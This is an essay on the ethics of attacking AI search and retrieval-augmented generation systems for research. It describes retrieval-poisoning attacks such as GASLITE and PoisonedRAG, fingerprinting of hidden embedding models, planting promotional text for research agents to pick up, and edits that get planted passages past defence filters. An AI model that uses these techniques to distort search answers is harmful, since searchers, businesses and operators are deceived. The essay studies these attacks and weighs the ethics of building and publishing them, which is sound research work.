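# The Ethics of Attacking Deployed Search Systems for Research: Purpose, Consent, Content Limits and Disclosure

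## Search systems, attack generators and the people a test can harm

A retrieval system, such as a web search engine, is software that finds and ranks documents for a query. In recent years, retrieval systems have also begun to supply documents to language models, which use them to write an answer and usually cite them. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and products that apply it to web pages are called AI search.

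Anyone who can publish on the web can try to influence what these systems return. An industry now does this for AI search, sometimes dishonestly, under the label generative engine optimization (GEO). Security researchers study the dishonest methods to measure how well a system's results hold up when someone tries to distort them, which the field calls robustness evaluation. They usually write the distorting text themselves. The tools they build would be useful to fraudsters as well as auditors, and a test on a live system reaches people who never agreed to take part. Judging such a study requires some knowledge of how these systems work, what an outsider can learn about them, and who could be harmed if something goes wrong.

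### From query to answer

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the risks of GEO, imagine a user who asks an AI search product for the best office chair. Long before the user asks, a crawler copies pages from the web and the operator stores them in an index. When the question arrives, the system usually narrows millions of pages to a manageable set using signals that are quick to compute, such as shared keywords, and then compares meanings with an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The system embeds the question, measures how close its list is to the list for each stored passage (most often by the cosine of the angle between them), and keeps the closest few passages.

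Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate passage together, whereas the embedding model handled them separately. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), the first stage typically passes on about 50 documents and the reranker keeps three or five. Those go to the language model along with the question and the operator's instructions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, writes the whole process as *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*), where *q* is the question, *D* the collection of documents, *R* the retriever, *P* the instructions, *F* the language model and *y* the answer.

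Outside text enters at *D*. An attacker only needs to add text to the collection, not read or delete anything in it. Tran and colleagues point out that when an operator gathers documents from public sites such as Wikipedia or LinkedIn, adding text to those pages is enough. If the retriever then picks it, that text becomes part of the language model's input, a few lines away from the operator's own instructions. To work, manipulation content has to reach the model and then change its answer. *MIRAGE* (2025), a study of attacks on hidden systems, counts an attack as successful only when both happen.

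### What an outsider can learn

How well a distorting page works depends a good deal on what its writer knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

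A team that downloads an open-source search system has white-box access and can work out exactly how each changed word would move a page up or down. Tran and colleagues give an example of grey-box access, in which the attacker can run text through the embedding model over a commercial interface but cannot see the model's internals. *RIPRAG* (2025) describes a strict black-box case. The attacker knows only that the target answers questions and has a database behind it, and can only add documents and chat.

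Papers use these labels differently. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) classifies an attacker who knows the embedding model and can compute with it as white-box. *RIPRAG* criticizes some earlier "black-box" work for relying on a fully visible retriever. Describing access to each component separately resolves much of this disagreement. An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model has white-box access to that component, but if the reranker, the instructions and the language model are hidden, the attacker has grey-box access to the system as a whole.

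Operators seldom reveal which embedding model they run, but *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) showed that this secrecy protects very little. The researchers ran a test system with each of 53 embedding models in turn, and a simulated attacker tried to identify the model from queries alone. The attacker could use only 19 of the models. For the other 34, the correct response was that the model was not on the list.

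When the system displays the passages it found, identifying its model is simple. The attacker sends 20 ordinary questions, collects the passages that come back, and runs the same questions over those passages with each of the 19 known models. The system uses the model that reproduces its results. When the system displays only a written answer, the attacker needs questions tuned to individual models. Each question pulls an unrelated subject into the results under one model and mostly fails under the others. If the answer is about that subject, the attacker has identified the model.

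| What the attacker can see | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Passages in ranked order | 100% |
| Three passages, order hidden | 94.3% |
| Written answer only | 92.5% (49 of 53) |
| Written answer only, in a full application with query rewriting and reranking | 83.0% (44 of 53) |

The full application was OpenWebUI, a popular open-source program that the researchers ran themselves. Most of the drop occurred because OpenWebUI rewrites users' questions before searching, and reranking made little difference. Garra and colleagues tested systems that retrieve mainly by embeddings, but not those that combine embeddings with keyword scores. The result is therefore strong evidence about chat-with-your-documents products but only suggestive about web-scale search. The researchers did not query any company's production system.

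Raelijohn and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with 13 open models, though their attacker starts with more information because the documents are public and the right model is always among the candidates. They also examined the drawbacks of possible defences. One defence is to discard passages that are not similar enough to the question. At a strict setting, this cut the number of generated questions that could identify the model from 1,249 to 194. The embedding model e5-large-v2 lost no retrieval quality at that setting, but another, LaBSE, went from finding 54 per cent of the relevant documents to finding under 2 per cent. An operator could instead hide the retrieved passages, but users could then no longer check where an answer came from, and the 92.5 per cent in the table suggests that hiding them would give little protection.

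Identifying a search system's embedding model turns a black-box attack into a grey-box one. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to guess or keep probing the live service. If the model can be downloaded by anyone, an attacker who has identified it can instead test pages offline, using methods that assume knowledge of the model, and publish only the pages that work.

Researchers may also have the same knowledge because the operator announced it, an employee leaked it, or someone broke in. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), which classifies attacks on a graph-based form of RAG, gives an open-source system and a compromised retrieval service as examples of the same access level. That is reasonable for measuring risk, since the computation is identical, but ethically the two have little in common. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) poses a dilemma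 based on this difference. Thieves steal a job-matching company's AI model, along with every application it ever processed, and post everything online. Researchers could use the stolen material to find out whether the model is biased and whether outsiders can manipulate it, which might do real good. But the applicants have asked for every copy to be deleted, and the study would prolong the wrong done to them.

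Inferring the model from queries is easier to defend because it uses access that every customer has, so a study that starts there measures a threat that already exists. When the target is a commercial service, though, the study uses the company's computing time, and naming the model in print discloses something the company had chosen to keep secret. Garra and colleagues' methods took between 20 and 400 queries. They defend the work by arguing that designers should stop relying on the model staying secret, and that the technique has honest uses, such as checking that a provider runs the model it advertises.

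### Attack generators and success rates

An attack generator is a program, often built on a language model, that produces manipulation content automatically. Its inputs are a query or topic (office chairs), a desired outcome (the answer recommends a particular chair) and whatever the access level provides, which may be rankings, scores, written answers or a copy of the embedding model for testing. Its output may be a product page, a review or a forum comment, often in many variants so that differently worded questions all retrieve one. Wen and colleagues divide the task into two parts, corresponding to the two hurdles. Some of the text is meant to match likely queries, and some is meant to change what the language model writes once the text is in its input. Many generators also revise their output repeatedly, based on how the system responded.

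The outcome can be a promotion, a demotion or a falsehood with no commercial purpose. *MIRAGE* distinguishes attacks on one valuable fact, such as an election result, from attacks on everything a given source document covers. A generator differs from a single misleading page because it makes further pages easy to produce. Writing a deceptive page by hand takes some skill and an afternoon, and so does writing the next one, whereas a working generator needs only a new query.

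Researchers usually report a generator's performance as its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a team tests 200 questions and plants one page for each. For 120 questions, the system retrieves the planted page and passes it to the language model, and in 90 of those cases the answer recommends the target. The attack success rate is 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent.

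Small changes in the set-up can change that number considerably. With the same generator, a team that skipped retrieval and pasted its text straight into the model's input would measure something closer to 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues found that the academic GEO studies they compared all took this shortcut by assuming that the optimised text was already among the candidates. The baseline also matters. If the untouched system already recommended the chair in 20 of the 90 cases, the planted pages changed 70 answers. Experimenters also decide what counts as success. The 49 out of 53 in the fingerprinting study includes cases where the right answer was "none of the models on my list".

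A high rate is evidence of a weakness but poor evidence of harm, because it doesn't measure how many people ask the question or what they do with the answer.

### The people within reach

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, define a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or be affected by, a system or the study of it. Direct stakeholders take part in the research, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without taking part. For an attack on a search system, the stakeholders are roughly as follows.

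- Searchers may act on a distorted answer. They have no way to tell a test page from any other page.
- The search company bears costs. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer security conferences, mentions processor time, staff effort and corrupted system state in its ethics guidelines.
- Website owners can find planted text on their forums or wikis, and their moderators, often volunteers, have to clear it out. Other owners lose visitors to the page that displaced theirs.
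- Rival businesses lose even when nobody attacks them. An answer that names three chairs has no room for a fourth.
- People named in the content can suffer from a false claim about them, which may outlive the test in copies and caches.
- The research team runs legal, professional and reputational risks, and its members may have to spend weeks with unpleasant material.
- Later victims of a published method are the people whom somebody else deceives with it, perhaps a year on and through a different product.

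Of these people, normally only the researchers have agreed to anything. Keeping the manipulated pages inside a laboratory copy of the system protects nearly all the others, but not the later victims, since a method developed in a sandbox may work just as well outside. Those victims are also the hardest to count. Davis and colleagues note that harm from security research can pass through a chain of researchers, developers and attackers, with no clear line of responsibility.

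### The Menlo principles, and two ways of reasoning about harm

The usual ethical reference point for this kind of work is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security issued after public comment. Dittrich and Kenneally led the writing. The report adapts the Belmont Report, the 1970s document behind American rules on medical and behavioural experiments, to research on computers and networks. Those rules cover studies that involve human subjects, and a computer scientist can often sincerely say that the subject is a piece of software. The main change in *The Menlo Report* is that its criterion is whether a study could harm people, even if they are not its subjects.

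It sets out four principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, which in research usually means informed consent. The principle explicitly covers people who are affected by a study without being its target, which describes a searcher who lands on a planted page fairly well. Beneficence asks researchers to avoid harm and to assess risks and benefits systematically for everyone involved. Only benefits to society count, so a publication for the research team does not.

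Justice concerns who carries the burden of the research. The report rules out picking subjects for convenience, as a team would if it tested demotion on a small shop because the shop was unlikely to complain. Respect for law and public interest covers legal due diligence, openness about methods and accountability for the consequences. Dittrich and Kenneally's group made this a separate principle partly because the laws on networks are numerous and often conflict.

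These principles draw on two ethical traditions that can lead to opposite conclusions. Consequentialists judge an act by the total benefits and harms it causes to everybody. Deontologists start from duties and the rights people hold against one another, and believe that a good total does not excuse violating them. USENIX's guidelines tie beneficence to consequentialism and respect for persons to deontology.

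Kohno and colleagues use a simplified hypothetical case to show how weighing harms and respecting rights can lead to different decisions. Researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can fix it, and by stipulation nobody will ever exploit it. If the researchers tell patients, some will be frightened into having a life-extending device removed, so weighing harms favours silence. But silence denies patients the chance to make an informed choice about their own bodies, so respecting rights favours telling them.

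Search experiments often produce a milder conflict between weighing harms and respecting rights. Say a team publishes a page praising a chair that does not exist, and 500 people see the chair in an AI answer and cannot buy it. Each person loses a few minutes, and the benefit might be a real improvement in a product that millions use. The experiment looks acceptable if we weigh only harm against benefit, but the team still deceived 500 people for its own purposes without asking them. Because the harm to each person in such tests tends to be tiny and the promised benefit large, most of them would pass that weighing. The objection from rights therefore matters more as a limit here than in, say, drug trials. How much it should limit these tests is open to argument. Kohno and colleagues treat rights as absolute only to sharpen the contrast, and acknowledge that many duties give way to more pressing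 ones. The four principles are not ranked, so when they conflict, a team has to choose between them and explain its choice.

### Why this is not an ordinary software bug

Security research's usual routine for handling bugs is poorly suited to search manipulation. In that routine, a researcher finds a defect in a program, tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch and then publishes. This settles many ethical questions because most of the danger has passed by the time the researcher publishes.

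A search engine that ranks a manipulative page highly is often doing what its designers intended, which is to take in pages by strangers and prefer those that match the question. A program that crashes on malformed files can reject them, but a search engine can't reject the web, and a manipulative page doesn't need to look malformed. Wen and colleagues stress that optimising a merchant's pages is not harmful in itself, and that honest and malicious practitioners may pursue the same objective with the same techniques. They differ largely in whether the content is true and whether the reader knows who paid for it, and neither can be determined from an embedding.

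Control of a search system is also divided among several companies. In the pipeline that Wen and colleagues describe, an external search engine may crawl and index the pages, the language model is a separate component, and the text can appear on a third party's platform such as Reddit. The embedding model may come from another supplier. Each company can change its own part and reasonably believe that the problem lies in someone else's. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX points researchers to coordinating bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which helps the report reach the companies involved but doesn't enable any one of them to solve the problem alone.

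There may also be no real patch to deliver. Operators can fix some weaknesses, for example by stripping out text that a page hides from human visitors before it reaches the language model. For the rest, the known defences reduce the risk without removing it. Tran and colleagues sort these defences into four stages: retrieval, reranking, writing the answer, and tracing a bad answer back to its source. NIST's account of a related field, attacks that fool classifiers, gives little reason for optimism. Researchers there repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke, and models that resist manipulation better tend to be less accurate.

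*The Menlo Report* observes that whether publishing a vulnerability does more good than harm depends on time, since attackers may exploit the information faster than defenders can act on it. With an ordinary bug, attackers lose that advantage once users install the patch, but with a general method for distorting search results they may keep it for years.

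## Deciding whether a new attack generator is justified

A general method for distorting search results may help attackers for years, so one of the most important ethical decisions, whether to build it at all, comes before any experiment. Researchers who go ahead tend to say that they attack in order to protect. Many of them mean it, and some are right, but people could give the same defence for almost any attack. Judging it requires checking what the results are for and whether a less dangerous attack would have produced them.

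### What each purpose requires

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people who depend on it. Researchers red-team search systems mainly to estimate a risk, compare systems, test a defence or inform the public.

An estimate of risk should reflect what real fraudsters could do with the access, money and skill they have. If the estimate has to hold for a few years, it must also allow for fraudsters getting better, so an attack stronger than any now in circulation becomes relevant.

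A comparison needs an attack that suits every system equally well, since otherwise the order of the systems mostly reflects the attack. The attack needn't be powerful. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models rank products when a seller pads a description with unsupported claims. It also tested equally long descriptions with supported claims. The unsupported padding significantly raised a product's rank with Qwen2.5-7B, made a marginal difference with MiMo-v2.5 and had no significant effect with GLM-5.3-Flash. This variation is reason enough for a company not to rely on a test that found no effect on someone else's model.

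Testing a defence is more demanding. A filter that catches today's spam may fail once a spammer works out what it detects, so the test needs an adaptive attack, which is one adjusted to that particular filter. The test also has to count the legitimate pages that the filter blocks, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking every page.

One clear working example is usually enough to inform the public. Readers can understand that outsiders can tamper with an AI recommendation without knowing whether an attack succeeds 40 or 90 per cent of the time.

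### From reusing an attack to automating one

A team has roughly four options, in order of rising risk: reuse a published attack, adapt one to a particular defence, build a new method, or automate a method so that it produces content at scale. The order isn't strict, because an adapted attack on a filter that millions of people rely on may do more damage than a new method that works only on a laboratory model. But each step up normally gives attackers more help, so a team should have evidence that the safer option couldn't answer its question.

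Reusing a published attack adds little to what attackers already have, so the team mainly has to show that its question is still unanswered, perhaps because nobody has tested this product or this kind of document. Adapting an attack makes sense once the published version fails and the team has a specific reason to suspect that the failure is due more to a quirk of the attack than to the defence. The team can state that suspicion in advance, make the one change that would test it, and stop when it has the result.

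To justify a new method, the team should show that existing attacks, competently run, give an answer it has reason to distrust, and that a different answer would change what somebody does. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) is a fair early example. Against one ranking model, the old spammer's trick of copying the query into the page lifted more than 80 per cent of irrelevant passages into the top 100, while the new attack lifted 15 per cent. On rank alone, there was no reason to build it. But a spam detector, at one of its settings, caught 80 per cent of the passages with copied queries and only 14 per cent of the new ones. The new attack therefore showed that operators couldn't rely on that kind of detector, which the old trick could not have shown. It also gave spammers a stealthier tool, and Liu and colleagues left one obvious remedy, further training of the ranking model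 on the attack texts, to future work.

Automation is the hardest step to justify, because few research questions are about scale. A test on 400 questions estimates a success rate to within about five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which is enough for nearly any decision, and a script that works only for those questions can produce the content. A generator that returns a finished page for any query does more than such a test requires. To justify building one, a team would need a research question that they could answer only with a large number of pages, such as whether a forum's moderators could keep up with thousands of varied pages, and evidence that a smaller run had not settled it.

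### Is a simple attack enough?

The main dispute in this area is how strong an attack researchers should build. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) showed that text on a web page can swing the recommendations of commercial AI search products. They say they did not look for the strongest attack. They wanted to show that such manipulation was practical, and simple techniques from earlier papers worked well. They present this as a matter of scope, but it is also an ethical matter, because once a simple attack has proved the point, extra strength mostly benefits attackers.

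Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, take the opposite view. They argue that weak attacks hide how vulnerable a system is, and that researchers should measure the worst case with full access to the embedding model. Their attack, GASLITE, joins a fixed message to a string of about 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), then repeatedly replaces tokens to move the whole passage's embedding closer to the average embedding of the target questions. They compared it with two older attacks on nine embedding models, using a collection of 8.8 million passages. One stuffs the passage with the target question, and the other, from 2023, also optimises its tokens. For four of the nine models, the table gives the share of about 50 questions for which a single planted passage reached the top ten results.

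| Embedding model | Question stuffing | Earlier optimised attack | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| E5 | 59% | 35% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 27% | 100% |
| Contriever | 96% | 49% | 100% |

An attacker can reach the top of the results with all four models, but MiniLM looks the safest of them when tested only with stuffing and the least safe when tested only with the earlier optimised attack. The earlier attack did badly on some models mainly because it optimised tokens that changed when they were converted to text and back. A researcher who relied on it would have mistaken this bug in the attack for robustness in the search system.

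Poor testing can exaggerate a risk as well. Many earlier studies used Contriever, which turned out to be unusually vulnerable to these attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a harder test in which the attacker knew the theme (Harry Potter, for instance) but not the exact questions. A single planted passage still reached Contriever's top ten results for every question. But even with ten passages, the attack succeeded on more than half the questions for only six of the nine models tested.

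Each side of the dispute is right for some purposes. When the purpose is to inform the public, the restraint of Nestaas and colleagues seems correct. Ben-Tov and Sharif list awareness among the benefits of publishing their attack, but a much weaker attack would have raised awareness too.

The case for strong attacks is better when the purpose is to test a defence. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried two filters. The first discards passages that read like gibberish. It stopped the basic version of GASLITE, but the attack kept most of its success when they made readable text part of its objective. The second discards passages whose embedding vectors are abnormally long. Against this filter, the adapted attack reached the top ten for only 9.6 per cent of questions, and the older attacks for almost none. They expect further work to raise the 9.6 per cent figure. The second filter still held up fairly well,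 and a defender has some reason to believe the result because a capable attacker had tried to break it.

A simple attack gives a lower bound on risk and a worst-case attack gives something like an upper bound, but the real risk may be far from both. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend assuming full access by arguing that many services run embedding models anyone can download. Garra and colleagues later managed to identify hidden models, which makes the assumption more realistic than it was in 2024. But the attack's effect weakened before it reached the reader. In a copy of OpenWebUI loaded with the seven Harry Potter novels, planted passages reached the language model for 65 per cent of 20 test questions, and the answer turned against Harry for 35 per cent.

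Much of the disagreement is about what a result can prove. A simple attack that succeeds is enough to show that the system is weak, but one that fails proves very little. This suggests starting with simple attacks and using stronger ones when those fail, or when the purpose is to make a comparison or test a defence.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also approximated the worst case without producing any usable text. They calculated the ideal embedding for a set of target questions and put it straight into the index, as though a passage had produced it. Nobody can post a list of numbers on a forum and have it rank, so the test gives attackers very little to copy. For large numbers of planted passages, they relied on this calculation instead of running the real attack. Its weakness is that there may be no real text with the ideal embedding. They could tell that the upper bound was realistic only because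 GASLITE had come fairly close to it. A team that needs only an upper bound for a similar model could now reasonably stop at the calculation.

### A study that claimed to add no attack capability

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested defences using published attacks and standard adaptive techniques. Many defences for RAG filter the retrieved passages before the language model receives them, and their developers report near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym suspected that the filters were detecting an incidental feature of how researchers had written the test attacks. PoisonedRAG, the most cited attack in this area, puts the exact target question at the start of every planted passage, so a filter can score well just by detecting that question.

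They tested seven published defences, and their own filter at three settings, against four published attacks on general, medical, financial and legal documents. Then they changed one feature of the planted passages at a time and checked whether the system still retrieved them and whether the filter still caught them.

For general questions, they used PoisonedRAG's own passages and deleted only the opening question from each. The system still retrieved 93 per cent of them, and the share of planted passages missed by RAGuard, the best of the published content filters they rebuilt, rose from 19 to 76 per cent. For medical documents, they padded the passages to a normal length with shuffled words. One stage of a filter called TrustRAG went from missing none to missing 83 per cent, and their own filter went from none to 99 per cent. Their filter still scored a planted passage as more suspicious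 than a genuine one about 95 per cent of the time, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. A study that reported only the ordering would have overlooked this failure.

They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used passages containing the target question, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the defence would use.

These results are limited because each condition rests on 40 questions and one embedding model, and most of the defences were reconstructions. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on PoisonedRAG's passages, deleting the question made little difference. The filter removed 99.6 per cent of the planted passages before the deletion and 98.0 per cent after. In an earlier draft, they had also found that a defence called DRS blocked most harmless documents, but the fault lay in their own reconstruction. Correcting it cut the false-alarm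 rate on medical documents from 94.5 to 3.5 per cent. Researchers should check their reconstruction of another team's defence for such errors before publishing that the defence fails.

Kumar and Sahaym's statement in their ethics section that the work "introduces no new attack capability" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In their threat model, any edit that lowers detection is an attack. They combined edits in what they call their strongest attack, which raised their filter's miss rate on general questions from 12 to 95 per cent while the system still retrieved 86 per cent of the passages. Another attack, which could query the filter up to 500 times per document, got 98 per cent of its passages past it. A malicious reader can learn from the paper which edits defeat which filters on which kinds of document, and can download the adaptive attacks.

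The claim that the study invented no new technique would be easier to defend. Other researchers had already noticed the repeated question and built attacks without it. The edits to the passages require no special access, and the main experiments took about 36 hours of processor time on an ordinary machine. An attacker who ran into one of these filters would probably have found the same edits before long. The study also showed defenders that a common way of testing their filters is unreliable. It looks justified, but only because the gain for defenders is larger than the small capability it adds for attackers, and it would have been better to argue this openly.

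Kumar and Sahaym say their planted passages are not fluent enough to pass for authoritative medical, financial or legal guidance. That reassurance also needs a closer look, because one of their edits starts from a genuine passage in the field and changes only the target fact.

### Signs that the purpose has drifted

A project can begin as a test and gradually become product development for attackers. The generator that Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Led to Mislead* may be an example. They trained language models on manipulations that had worked, then trained them further to prefer sentences that raised a page the most while still reading naturally. One of the models moved 26 per cent of pages from places 51–100 into the top ten after the first stage, and 45 per cent after the second. The finished generator writes its sentence in one go, without querying the target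 system.

Defenders learned little from the generator's success rate. Against a ranking system built on a language model, it got 19 per cent of such pages into the top ten, compared with 16 per cent for the best earlier attack. Those three points would hardly change a search company's plans, though the generator's speed and stealth would help an attacker. GASLITE, by contrast, raised the success rate on one model from an earlier attack's 27 per cent to 100 per cent, which changes the assessment of whether that model is safe.

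Rewarding stealth is not a bad sign in itself, since a team that tests a spam filter has to try to get past it. The team should be judged by what it does with the result. Bigdeli and colleagues ran their text past a spam detector and a language classifier, and they count its success in evading them as a strength of the method. They also analysed 200 cases in which the generator failed, and they note that the findings could show defenders what makes a ranking hard to manipulate, but also propose using them to raise the success rate. They suggest using the generator in attacks on RAG systems as well, while leaving countermeasures, such as training detectors on its output, for later work. None of this shows bad intent, and someone may yet build the detector, but on the evidence so far, the attack has advanced a good deal further than the protection.

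The same test applies to generators that researchers reward for recommendations or sales. Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to promote an invented phone, raising the share of shopping questions for which it appeared in the top ten from zero to 76 per cent. They also tracked five real brands and found that none lost more than about four percentage points of visibility. A team interested only in promotion would have had little reason to measure the effect on rivals.

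Xia and colleagues write that they study manipulation to defend the integrity of rankings. Their experiments support this, because they tested a defence and also looked for the harm it might do, which people who use protection as a cover don't usually do. The defence was a penalty for unsupported claims. With correct labels for which claims had support, it cut the share of padded descriptions in the top three from 65 to 43 per cent without pushing down any honest ones. But when they removed the evidence behind honest sellers' claims, the share of those sellers' detailed descriptions in the top three fell from 75 to 45 per cent, almost as low as the share for fabricated ones. A small business with few reviews or certificates could easily be in that position. They conclude that they have not validated an automatic defence.

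A team's purpose is easier to check before the work starts than after. A reviewer can ask whose decision the result will inform, what result would make the team stop, and which defensive measurement the team will report alongside the success rate. The reviewer can also ask whether the study would still be worth publishing if the attack failed, as a real test of a defence should be.

### Conflicts of interest

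Money can push a project in the same direction. A researcher who also sells GEO services has a reason to publish the main result but withhold the details a search company needs, because a generator that promotes clients' pages is worth more to the business if defenders never learn to stop it. There may be many such clients, since Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller gains by manipulating an AI search product even though all of them lose when everyone does it. *The Menlo Report* counts only benefits to society, so the researcher's income could not help justify the study.

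A researcher who sells security services faces a different temptation, to produce alarming numbers that attract customers. Such numbers are easy to get by choosing a fragile target like Contriever or giving the attacker more access than a real one would have.

Working in either business does not make a researcher's results false, and people who do this work for a living often know the most about it. An employer's name proves little by itself. Three of Liu's co-authors worked at Alibaba, which runs large shopping sites and has good reason to want to understand manipulation. Academics also face pressures, because reviewers reward a new attack for beating the last one, and the developers of a defence look better if they test it on an attack it can catch. The survey by Kumar and Sahaym cannot show why so many evaluations used passages containing the tell-tale question. The most likely reason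 is convenience, but using those passages made the defences look more effective than they were.

A team with something to sell should at least disclose that interest. It can also promise in writing not to use the generator for clients, and ask someone with no stake in the outcome to run the final comparison. Fixing the targets, baselines and pass marks before the first run also helps, because it leaves the team less room to choose the result that best helps sales. Xia and colleagues set a pass mark in advance for the automatic judges their defence would need, and reported in the abstract that every judge they tested failed it.

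## Choosing between a sandbox, one's own pages and the live web

Once a team decides an attack is worth testing, it has to choose where to run it. In a sandboxed test, the manipulated pages exist only in a private copy of the system, or in search results that the researchers alter before the model receives them. In an own-page test, the researchers publish on a website they control and direct a real product to it. In a live-web test, they publish on the public web and wait for real search systems to find the text.

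Moving from a sandbox to one's own pages to the live web exposes more people, but it also lets researchers measure more of what they would otherwise assume. A manipulated page changes someone's answer only if it stays online, a search engine indexes it, the AI search product retrieves it for that person's question, and the manipulation affects the language model's output. If *s*, *i*, *r* and *m* are the probabilities of these steps, each given the earlier ones, the attack works with probability *s* × *i* × *r* × *m*. Most sandbox tests measure only *m* and treat the other steps as certain. A live-web test measures the combined probability, but the public can encounter the manipulated page.

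### Sandboxes

The most tightly controlled sandbox replays a fixed set of pages. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, asked two Claude models for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lets customers save the text its web tool extracts from a page and resubmit it later as a search result. The researchers saved the pages behind each answer and picked one business, usually one the answer had left out. They edited a single page on their own computer to try to move that business to first place, then gave the model the whole set again in the original order.

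Since nothing else changed, a new ranking had to come from the edit or the model's randomness. To check for randomness, the researchers replayed the unedited pages 20 times for each of eight combinations of query and model. The chosen business never came first in those 160 runs. With edits, it came first in 62 of 124 trials. When the researchers repeated each of the 62 successful edits ten times in new sessions, it came first in 80.5 per cent of the repeats.

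This procedure would be very hard to defend outside a sandbox. Only 12 trials succeeded at the first attempt, and the others had up to 19 more attempts, with a language model revising the edit after each failure. The models under attack wrote 1,573 answers in all, and no customer saw them because the tests ran in a sandbox. On the live web, nearly every answer would have required a new version of a public page, often with false claims about a real business and its rivals.

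*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write their own search queries. A proxy in its framework, SearchGEO, intercepts each query and returns saved Google results in which planted pages have replaced either the top result or the top three. The test had 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question ran under six kinds of manipulation and once with clean results, making 308 cases for each of 13 models. The share of manipulated cases in which the model recommended the planted product or service ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

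A proxy also lets researchers vary one thing at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, one kind of attack succeeded in 39 per cent of cases with one planted page, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three, as long as the pages seemed to come from different sources. In another kind of attack, repeating the same source made little difference. Moving three planted pages up or down the results had no detectable effect. To learn this on the live web, Chen and colleagues would have had to publish false advice about health and money, get those pages into chosen positions in real search results and then rearrange them.

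Both sandboxes skip what may be the hardest part of an attack, which is getting a page into the search results. SIREN gives the model the edited page. SearchGEO assumes "placement success", Chen and colleagues' term for at least one planted page appearing in the results for every query the attacker targets. They state that their rates do not directly predict how often attacks would work on the real web. The 77 per cent figure probably depends most on this assumption, because getting three seemingly independent pages into one set of ten results is much harder than getting one in.

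In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) removed part of this assumption without posting anything online. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics and noted which user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, each agent retrieved most often for each topic. Then they intercepted the agents' live search results. Only when an agent's own search returned the chosen page did their software add about 13 words promoting an invented name to the page's snippet (the short extract shown under a search result's link).

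| Agent | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports with the invented name, among those runs | Reports with the invented name, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

A sandbox in which retrieval was guaranteed would have produced results similar to the third column instead of the fourth. How often the agents retrieved the chosen page also varied by topic. For questions about weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved it, so the attack could not work.

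Zhang and colleagues still assumed that moderators would leave the comment up, that Google would index it, and that Google would choose those 13 words for the snippet. The last assumption is a strong one, since a typical thread in their data has about 1,000 words, so they also ran a version in which the agents received full threads with about 130 words added at the end. The invented name appeared in 30 to 53 per cent of the reports whose agents had retrieved a chosen thread, so the finding does not depend on snippets alone. But the researchers picked their targets from the agents' search logs, which an attacker can't see in a closed product.

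Companies also limit what researchers can test in a sandbox. Caville and colleagues looked for the same save-and-return functions at OpenAI and Google, did not find both at either company, and tested only Claude. Zhang and colleagues could intercept searches only in software they ran themselves.

A sandbox protects bystanders during the test but not people the attack is used against later. It may even put them in more danger, because researchers can make unlimited attempts in a sandbox and so can develop a stronger attack than they would in a cautious live-web test. A team that never publishes a false page may still end up with a program that automatically finds effective ones. The order of the settings, from sandbox to live web, reflects exposure during the study, not the total harm the study may cause.

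### The researchers' own pages

A sandbox can't include the parts of a commercial product that the company keeps hidden, such as the instructions to the model, the filters and the way the product extracts text from a page. A test of the live product on the researchers' own pages includes all of them. In early 2024, Nestaas and colleagues at ETH Zurich filled 50 pages on their laboratory's domain with invented cameras, books and news. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between a camera on that domain and a real one from Nikon or Fujifilm.

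Their questions named the laboratory's domain, which protected the public. The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so someone asking for a good camera would not have come across them without naming the laboratory's site, which few shoppers would do. The team could also add and remove the manipulation on otherwise similar pages, which made the comparison cleaner than most tests on a live product.

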